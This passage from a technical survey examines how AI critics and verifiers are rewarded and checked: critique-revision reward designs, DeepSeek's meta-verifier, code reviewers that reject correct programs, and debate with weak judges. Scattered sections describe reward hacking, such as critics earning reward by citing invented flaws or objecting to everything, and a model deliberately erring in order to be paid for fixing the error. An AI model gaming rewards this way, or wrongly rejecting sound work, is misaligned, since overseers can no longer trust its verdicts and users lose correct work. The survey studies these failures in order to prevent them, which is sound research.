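These thresholds may explain the two failures. The generator got about 34% of the GSM8K test problems wrong, which is above the repair reward's threshold of 17% but below the plain reward's 50%. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would then do best by objecting to everything under the repair reward and endorsing everything under the plain reward, and the trained critics did move in those directions. However, this assumes that an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one. If repairs were three times as likely as damage, the plain reward's threshold would be 25%, and objecting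 to everything would be the better strategy under that reward too. *Critique-RL* offers a more general explanation, which is that all three rewards depend only on the generator's answers and so train the critic's judgement only indirectly.

### Training judgement before advice

The remedy in *Critique-RL* has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point only when its verdict on the original answer is right. In the second, it earns the plain revision reward plus a smaller reward for a right verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The verdict reward is ordinary accuracy, so a developer would do better to use the base-rate-weighted rule if the mix of right and wrong answers were more lopsided.

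The table shows results for a generator and critic with 7 billion parameters each. CTRL is an earlier method that trains the critic on revisions alone.

| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a critic | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| After revision with CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| After revision with two-stage training | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Right verdicts, CTRL | 71.4% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
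| Right verdicts, two-stage training | 85.2% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

The average gain over having no critic was 9.0 points on these three tests and 5.7 points on two others that the critic had not trained for. Some of this gain could come from the extra computation. But a generator trained directly to give right answers reached only 52.4% on MATH with a majority vote over three attempts, which takes roughly as much computation as an answer, a critique and a revision.

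Further tests with the 3-billion-parameter models suggest that the verdict reward matters more than the exact form of the revision reward. Full training reached 48.6% accuracy on MATH. Replacing the plain reward in the second stage lowered this only slightly, to 48.2% with the improvement reward and 47.7% with the repair reward. The repair reward evidently does much less harm when a separate reward keeps the critic's verdicts accurate. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%.

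On MATH, the gains were much smaller with generators that already solved most of the problems, as expected from the accounting. The 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of MATH problems from 84.6% to 86.6%, even though 93% of its verdicts were right. For Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3%. On TheoremQA, a harder test that covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, both generators started below 22%, so they had far more wrong answers to correct. The critic raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 8.8 points, but Qwen2.5-72B's by only 2.1.

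### Other prices for the four outcomes

Tang and colleagues also combine two rewards, but they reward revisions only when the critic has correctly judged an answer to be wrong. The generator then writes eight revisions, and the critic earns the fraction that are correct, on top of the one point it gets for any correct verdict. The critic therefore can't earn the revision reward by giving vague advice about an answer it has endorsed, or by objecting to an answer that was already right.

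Training began with 600 steps on verdicts alone, because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, and continued for 300 steps with both rewards. For a generator based on Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 14.4% without a critic to 21.2% with one. With a critic trained only on verdicts for all 900 steps, accuracy was 19.6%, so most of the gain came from better judgement and only 1.6 points from the revision reward. With a stronger generator, the second phase raised accuracy from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

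Tang and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong answer to each training problem. But even when right and wrong answers are equally common, their two rewards combined favour objecting. If 30% of revisions succeed, a critic that rejects every answer averages 0.65 points, compared with 0.5 for one that endorses every answer.

*ProCrit* likewise rewards feedback only when it leads to a verifiable correction, and treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral. This discourages generic advice, but it also means the critic gets no reward from the revision when it endorses a right answer. Its only incentive to endorse one is the separate reward for scoring answers accurately.

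*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward to each of the four outcomes: 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1.0 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and −0.1 for staying wrong. The model being trained is the one that revises, and there is no real critic. The model answers a science question and receives a stock reply that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses support, but contains no information about the problem. It then has to decide whether to change its answer, and the tone of the reply doesn't indicate whether it should.

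For each reward, the next table shows how likely it must be that an answer is wrong before objecting (or, for the reward from Xu and colleagues, revising) earns more than leaving the answer alone.

| Reward | *R* = 30%, *D* = 30% | *R* = 30%, *D* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain revision reward | 50% | 25% |
| 1.0 for a repair, 0.2 for a preserved answer | 17% | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues, both rewards weighted equally | 43% | 43% |
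| Xu and colleagues | 59% | 33% |

The plain reward's thresholds maximise accuracy. The four-outcome reward leads to more cautious thresholds, because the model loses 1.6 points when a correct answer is broken rather than kept, but gains only 1.1 points when a wrong answer is repaired rather than left wrong. The double reward used by Tang and colleagues does not depend on the damage rate, since the penalty for a needless objection is the same whether or not the generator then breaks its answer.

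On average across three science benchmarks, training with the four-outcome reward and some additions raised accuracy after the stock reply from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. In a step-by-step comparison on the larger model, rewarding only the final answer barely changed the net gain from revision, which went from 0.11 points before training to 0.17. Treating the four outcomes separately raised it to 4.2 points, and adjusting their weights raised it to 5.1. Of the remaining gain, the last 2.5 points came from a second model that reads the exchange, reasons briefly and decides on a final answer, rather than from the reward.

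Training also made the model break more right answers. On the chemistry benchmark, the smaller model repaired 1.0% of all its answers and broke 1.5% before training. After training, it repaired 16.5% and broke 6.0%, a repair rate of 33% of wrong answers and a damage rate of 12% of right ones. These rates raise accuracy for a model that starts at 50.5%, but they would lower it for a model that started above 74%.

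Rewarding a model more for fixing a wrong answer than for keeping a right one is risky when the same model writes both the first answer and the revision, because it could get more reward by making a mistake first and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by concentrating training on the revision. First-answer accuracy fell slightly for the smaller model and stayed level or rose for the larger one, so there is no clear sign that the models learned to do this.

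### Keeping only the critiques that worked

A developer can also use revisions to select critiques for the generator to learn from, without training the critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, on-policy critique distillation. A strong model writes several answers to each question, a weaker model critiques them, and the strong model revises. The method keeps a critique only if the revision is right and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The strong model then learns to predict without the critique what it would have predicted with it. The cycle repeats with new answers, so the critiques address the model's current mistakes.

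The separate check is necessary because a right revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. The generator may have found its own mistake, or its first answer may already have been right. In either case, a critique that reports an invented flaw can pass the revision test, and catching it requires checking whether the flaw is real. A critic can also succeed by solving the problem and stating the answer, so Tang and colleagues filtered their fine-tuning data to remove critiques that risked doing this.

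An experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests how much credit a critic can get for the generator's own work. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, their strong model scored 61.6% without critiques and 72.1% after revising with the weak model's critiques. It still scored 71.3% when given a randomly chosen critique of one of its other answers to the same question. When they chose, where possible, a critique that had previously made the model change a right answer to a wrong one, it scored 68.3%. A second attempt with almost any critique therefore produced most of the improvement, but the experiment did not include revision without a critique, so it can't show how much came from the second attempt alone. The developer could subtract the success rate of revisions made without a critique from the critic's reward, so that the critic is rewarded only for the improvement its critique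 adds.

Distillation raised the strong model's average IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7% without critiques at the time of use. On science questions, a different model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training but fell to 39.3% after ten. The 42.7% figure is the best of several measurements on the same 121 test questions, so it probably overstates the gain. The method also requires knowing whether each revision is right, which limits its use on the problems that motivate it, where nobody can reliably check the strong model's answers.

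### What happens when critique is repeated

Many systems run the cycle of critique and revision several times. If the repair and damage rates stay the same in every round, accuracy after *n* rounds is

$$a_n = \frac{R}{R+D} + \left(a_0 - \frac{R}{R+D}\right)(1-R-D)^n$$

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the initial accuracy. Repetition thus pulls accuracy toward the break-even level from either side. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, five rounds would take a generator from 40% up to 72%, but would take another from 95% down to 77%.

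*The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports this pattern in a small test by Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI data services. Two models went through five rounds of critique on 50 visual reasoning tasks. On the tasks that were easy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 56.9%, which Snorkel AI attributes to the critic inventing flaws. On those it had always failed, accuracy rose from 0% to 60%, but only three tasks improved. Sorting tasks by their first score also exaggerates the contrast, since some very high and very low scores are due to luck and would move toward the middle even without critique.

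Research on larger samples also finds frequent damage, even from a single round of revision. In Zhang's study, one revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on the yes/no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics. Telling models more forcefully to change their answers increased damage more than it increased repairs.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same program, with no memory of earlier rounds. The programs were 800 human submissions to 20 programming contest problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time, it broke 29.3% of working programs per round and repaired 6.2% of broken ones. If those rates continued, about 17% of the programs would work in the long run. When it rewrote the whole file each time, it broke fewer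 working programs (16.5%) but also repaired fewer broken ones (4.0%).

Some programs kept changing from round to round. In one case the model changed the expression `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, decided in the next round that this was a bug, and changed it back, with a confident explanation each time. The setup was unusually hard because the prompt contained the program but not the problem the program was supposed to solve, and the model couldn't run any tests. The damage rates are probably much higher than those of a current coding agent that knows the problem and can run tests.

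Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that controls how readily it edits. Suppressing this pattern stopped all edits, which preserved every correct program but left the faulty ones unrepaired. An adjustment like this changes how often the model objects without making it better at finding bugs.

Better evidence about what is wrong can keep revision from breaking as much correct work, without reducing repairs. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of correcting formal specifications written by language models. When a language model diagnosed the problems, revision broke 11.8% of the correct specifications and did more harm than good. When a deterministic procedure diagnosed them, revision broke only 1.3%. On one logic benchmark, the deterministic procedure also led to slightly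 more repairs (13.2% of all specifications, compared with 12.7%). For code, *ExeCRE* (2026) discards tests that come from unreliable reference programs, because a bad test can lead a model to revise code that already works. With ExeCRE, accuracy did not dip in the early rounds for either model tested.

Where no such evidence exists, the system can try to predict which answers will benefit from revision. Zhang trained classifiers to predict this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But Zhang calls these results exploratory, and the classifiers sometimes failed badly. On questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%.

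## Checking that each reported flaw exists

A critic can correctly call a proof flawed but cite flaws that don't exist. Such a critique can still earn full reward if the reward depends only on the verdict, and sometimes even if it depends on the revision. It can also mislead the proof's author, who may check the cited flaws, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the flawed proof is sound.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recent models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, and eleven models then judged them. On average, the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis, so about one correct rejection in five had wrong or incomplete reasons. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the figures were 73% and 55%.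 Some of the critiques that didn't match the experts' analysis may have cited a real but secondary error, so the share that relied on invented flaws is probably lower.

### How DeepSeek rewarded real flaws

The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this problem while training a critic for mathematical proofs. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain, experts first gave each proof a score *s*. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The critic had to describe any issues it found and then predict the score. If it followed the required format and predicted *s*′, it earned

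$$1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula doesn't include the issues themselves. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove. A critic that also gives the proof 0, but reports a nonexistent arithmetic error, earns the full point.

DeepSeek's solution was a second model, which it calls a meta-verifier. Experts graded a set of the critic's analyses, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict their grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade *m* is 0 if none of the reported issues holds up and 0.5 if only some do. It is 1 if they all do and the analysis has no other faults, such as a score that doesn't fit the issues. The critic's reward became

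$$(1 - |s' - s|) \times m$$

DeepSeek multiplies the two parts, so a response that gives the right score but supports it only with invented flaws earns nothing. Averaging the parts would have given that response half a point. The table shows what several responses earn if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Expert's score | Critic's response | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives 0, citing the real flaw | 1 | 1 |
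| 0 | Gives 0, citing only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Reports no flaws and gives 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gives 0.5, citing only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Reports no flaws and gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Gives 0.5, citing an invented flaw | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Reports no flaws and gives 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new reward gives the critic more incentive to endorse a proof when it can't locate a suspected flaw, because an endorsement may still earn some reward while a guess at the flaw will probably earn none. This doesn't seem to have hurt the critic's judgement, since its score predictions stayed as accurate as before. On proofs held out from training, the average grade of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the critic had been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

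Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly, using experts' annotations to check the reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, a critic trained on verdicts alone caught 67.3% of the invalid ones. Rewarding its reasons too raised this to 72.1%, a difference of only a few proofs, and barely changed the false-alarm rate, from 34.5% to 33.9%. The mix of training examples had a larger effect on false alarms. Adding more annotated proofs, which were disproportionately flawed, raised the false-alarm rate to 43.2%. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had accepted then lowered it to 18.6%.

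DeepSeek also used the product to train the generator to assess its own proofs. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws. The generator's total reward weights the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. The generator gets no reward for a fatally flawed proof if it calls the proof correct, but up to 0.24 if it reports the real flaws.

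### How a proof earns the label "sound"

As the generator improved, DeepSeek needed labels for new and harder proofs and used the critic and the meta-verifier to produce them. The critic writes several independent analyses of each proof. When an analysis reports an issue, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis produces a confirmed issue, the proof gets a 1, the label for a sound proof. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

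A label of "sound" therefore means that repeated searches found no flaw that survived checking. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of finding a proof's flaw, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws. Kong and colleagues' final critic accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. In their test, single passes caught 77% of invalid proofs and the eight combined caught 85%, whereas eight independent passes would have caught practically all of them. False alarms also overlapped, so the share of valid proofs wrongly rejected rose only from 19% for single passes to 21% for eight, rather than to the 81% expected from independent passes.

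### Why a separate check can help

Meta-verification relies on the idea that judging a specific alleged error is easier than searching a whole proof for errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The model ranked a flawed solution as more suspicious than a valid one 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions. When judging specific alleged errors, it ranked a substantial error above a spurious or minor one 90% of the time.

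The OSVerify system first proposes possible errors, looking at the whole solution and then at smaller parts of it. A separate step classifies each alleged error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats the classification 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes for any one alleged error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a majority-style vote in which the same model judged the whole solution 16 times. They set both thresholds so that each method wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, OSVerify caught 70.4% of flawed solutions and voting caught 38.4%. On the research-level problems, OSVerify caught 58.0% and voting caught 35.9%. Training the checking step raised OSVerify's results to 89.6% and 62.3%. They chose the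 thresholds on the same solutions they tested, so the results on new solutions would probably be somewhat worse.

With stronger models, OSVerify also found errors in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed. Experts confirmed the errors, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. These results are good evidence that the method can find real mistakes in difficult work, but they don't measure its false-alarm rate.

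The effect of a separate check on the critic's rates is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the share of right objections that the checker confirms and *v* the share of wrong ones. If only confirmed objections count, the critic's rates become

$$h' = h\,u \qquad f' = f\,v$$

Suppose the checker confirms 90% of the example critic's right objections and 10% of its wrong ones. Among 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, false alarms fall from 9,990 to 999, and the share of objections that are right rises from 0.8% to 6.7%. But the system catches 72 flaws instead of 80. Checking objections can't raise the hit rate, because *u* can't be above 1.

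### Code reviewers that invent bugs

For code, a developer can check an objection by running the program. This check is needed because models that judge code only by reading it can reject correct programs. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct programs and asked whether each met its requirements. GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 89% when the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict and fix any problem. Because all of the code was correct, the study could not test whether the longer prompt also helped models catch bugs.

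Their follow-up from March 2026, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, adds a buggy version of each program. It covers more than 700 tasks from HumanEval and two similar benchmarks, MBPP and QuixBugs. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each of five models rejected.

| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
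| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for only an explanation had mixed effects, but asking for both an explanation and a fix raised every model's false-alarm rate on all three benchmarks. The gain in bugs caught was small. GPT-4o missed 2.4% of the HumanEval bugs when asked only for a verdict and none when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate, *h*/*f*, fell from 3.7 to 1.4.

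Most of the wrongful rejections cited flaws that did not exist. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% alleged faulty logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% added a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

The study also examined the explanations for correct rejections. On HumanEval, GPT-4o described the bug's symptom correctly in 98% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 59%. The 59% figure probably understates how often it understood the bug. In one example, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. A model explained exactly this, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it called the problem "missing logic" rather than a wrong value.

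Many of these models are now old, but newer ones can still be too strict. Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them, the model applied too strict a standard, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error. Claude Opus 4.8 was instead too lenient, accepting 96% of valid proofs but also 62% of invalid ones.

### Running the proposed fix

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* also tests a filter that uses the model's own fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

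- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the program.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice. If this settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

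Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of bugs missed rose slightly, from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval and from 14.5% to 16.5% on QuixBugs, where the tests are weaker. If one program in ten were buggy, the share of correct objections would rise from 16% to 39% at the HumanEval rates.

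These gains depend heavily on the tests. The benchmark's tests are nearly an answer key, and a developer with tests that good could run them instead of asking a model for a verdict. In ordinary projects, where tests cover less, the filter would dismiss more objections that point to real bugs. It may be more realistic to require a failing input with every objection, as Deng and colleagues did when training their judge of programs.

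### Paying only for confirmed failures

A developer can build this kind of check into the training of both the generator and the critic. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic reads an output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An external validator then checks the claim. If the validator confirms it, the critic gets 1 point and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the generator gets the point.

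For short biographies, the critic quotes a claim and gives the number of the sentence that contains it. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes the claim, which stops the critic from inventing quotations. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes an input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution.

With an 8-billion-parameter generator writing eight-sentence biographies, Wu and colleagues' method used about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every fact used 439,000. After training, 88.9% of the generator's facts were correct with their method, compared with 86.7% with the other. Their method relies on a good validator, though. When they replaced the validator's answers with random ones in a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell slightly below its level before training.

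The critic's reward falls as the generator improves because fewer errors remain, even if the critic is no worse at finding them. By the sixteenth round of training on biographies, the validator confirmed about 40% of the critic's allegations. When Wu and colleagues left the critic untrained, the figure quickly fell to about 19%, because the generator learned to avoid the errors that critic usually looked for. In the programming experiment, an untrained critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%.

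If the generator stopped making errors, every allegation would earn zero and the critic would have nothing to learn from. It would still object every time, because it is instructed to report exactly one error and can't endorse an output. Outside training, such a critic has a false-alarm rate of 100% unless it is used with the validator. A developer could discourage these false alarms by giving the critic partial credit for declining to object, much like the reward for answering "I don't know".

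The generator's reward has a related weakness. If a biography contains three false claims but the critic challenges a true one, the validator correctly dismisses the objection and the generator earns the full point, as it would for an accurate biography.

### What a second model adds

When no tests or reference works exist, a developer might ask a different model for a second review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 samples written by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer,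 rather than because it was a different model from the one that wrote the samples.

Song attributes 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings (9.4%) to gaps or biases in the reviewing model's knowledge. Most of these (136) claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not include it. Song identified these cases by keywords and did not check the classification by hand.

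Severity labels were little help in deciding which findings to check first. The outside models marked 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones. For Claude's reviews, the figures were 54.5% and 28.2%. A major or critical label therefore multiplied the odds that a finding was correct by about 1.3 for the outside models and 1.9 for Claude.

Song counted every finding that did not match a planted error as false, though some may have been real flaws that were already there. Every item also contained planted errors, so the study can't measure how often a second model objects to sound work. This matters because, in an additional test on older data, adding another model's review raised the hit rate for one generator's answers and lowered it for another's, and the false-alarm rate moved in the same direction each time. These changes may only reflect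 how readily the mixed pair objected.

### Shared errors and missed flaws

Using another model as the checker reduces false alarms only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the critic. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. DeepSeek's critic is more exposed to this problem than most, because the final version of the model is both the critic and the checker.

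In the earlier calculation, a checker that confirmed 10% of wrong objections cut false alarms to 999. If the checker shared enough of the critic's misconceptions to confirm 60% of wrong objections, 5,994 false alarms would remain and only 1.2% of confirmed objections would be right. A developer can measure this share by having experts review a sample of confirmed objections. Testing the checker on randomly invented flaws is not enough, because a checker similar to the critic is likely to confirm more of the flaws the critic invents.

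Checking objections also doesn't catch wrong endorsements. Shao and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier to treat a report of "no errors" as reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones. When an expert's score is available, the other half of the reward penalises such an endorsement. Automatic labelling has no expert score, so a flawed proof becomes a training example of a sound one if every analysis misses the flaw. If 70% of new proofs were flawed and the critic always missed the flaw in 5% of those, about one in ten of the proofs labelled "sound" would be flawed, even if every other label was right.

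OSVerify has the same limit, since a solution with no alleged errors gets a score of zero and passes. On Hard2Verify, another set of difficult mathematics problems, it caught about 85% of flawed solutions. Training the checking step didn't improve that result, because the system had not proposed a valid error in any of the solutions it missed. Searching smaller parts of each solution helped on other problems, but most of that gain came from the first two rounds of splitting. To measure how many flaws still get through, a developer also has to audit some of the outputs that pass.

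## Debates in which the critic may agree

A developer can let the criticized model answer an objection instead of asking a separate model to check it. In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge, who may know much less than either of them, and the judge's decision determines which model gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that even a weak judge would reward honest answers. In their first experiment, two agents argued about an image by revealing a few of its pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

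Several later experiments used questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could respond between turns, and debate then worked better than a single adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed for the first time that training models to win debates could make the judge more accurate. But a debater in these experiments could help the judge just by quoting the story, so the results are weaker evidence about finding flaws in work that the judge can see in full.

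### What an objection tells the judge

Many debates assign each side a position. A critic that must oppose the answer objects to right and wrong answers alike, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. The ratio *h*/*f* is then 1, and the judge can learn only from the content of the objection, not from the fact that the critic objected. If the critic is free to agree, whether it objects is also evidence, and its agreement can keep a judge from rejecting a right answer.

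| Design | What earns the reward | What an uninformed critic or adviser would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opposing sides | The judge rejects the answer | Object to everything |
| Critic free to agree | The critic's verdict is right | Give whichever verdict is right more often |
| Single adviser | The judge accepts the adviser's answer | Defend any answer |

The benefit of a debate also depends on who judges it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people, but not weaker AI models, correct their judgments. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence their verdict.

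*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with fixed sides to a protocol that allows concessions. Two advisers start with different answers to an expert-level question. In each round they identify the point on which they disagree, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. Weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with fixed sides. The comparison covers only cases where at least one adviser started with the right answer, so it leaves out those where both start with the same wrong answer, and choosing between the two advisers at random would be right about half the time. Even when one adviser starts out right, both can settle on the wrong answer and the judge can go along, which the paper calls the "agreement trap".

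### The May 2026 experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a critic that could agree or object. The tests used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In each pairing, a stronger model wrote the solution and played the critic, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and solution.

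The judge saw one of four formats: the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence (the single adviser), the answer with the critic's opening verdict and reasons, or a full debate with two further rounds of speeches from both sides. Nobody trained the models for these roles.

The next table shows the judges' scores from a later write-up by Elasky and colleagues, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The measure, macro-F1, combines precision and recall separately for right and wrong answers and then averages the two results, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

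| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Single adviser | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

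Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech, and the later speeches added nothing measurable. The size of the benefit is less certain. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler judge prompt halved debate's advantage over the single adviser, from 14 points to 7. With the original prompt, the advantage fell to 3 points when the 122B model also served as the judge, because the stronger judge needed less help.

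Debate improved on the single adviser mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. These mistakes fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus, and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair. Judges did not reject correct answers more often.

Because the critic was allowed to agree, it could also reassure the judge when an answer was right. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of right answers. Adding the critic's opening cut this to 0.8%, although wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

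Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. The share of its correct verdicts in which it had done its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge accepted the program after wrongly claiming that it handled this case separately.

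Even the judges that checked more carefully relied heavily on the critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The hardest problems probably account for some of this gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critics' verdicts.

The later write-up adds mathematics problems and gives a reason to compare debate with showing the judge the answer alone, as well as with the single adviser. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it saw the answer alone, 0.68 with the single adviser and 0.75 with a full debate. In this case debate avoided the harm done by the adviser's one-sided defence but did not improve on the answer alone.

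### Which mistakes the critics made

In all five pairings, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. The last two columns of the next table give these mistakes as shares of all answers. The hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Critic | Answers that were wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrongful endorsements | Needless objections |
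|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 78% | 1% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 49% | 3% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 47% | 4% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 73% | 5% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 63% | 16% | 13.0% | 10.7% |

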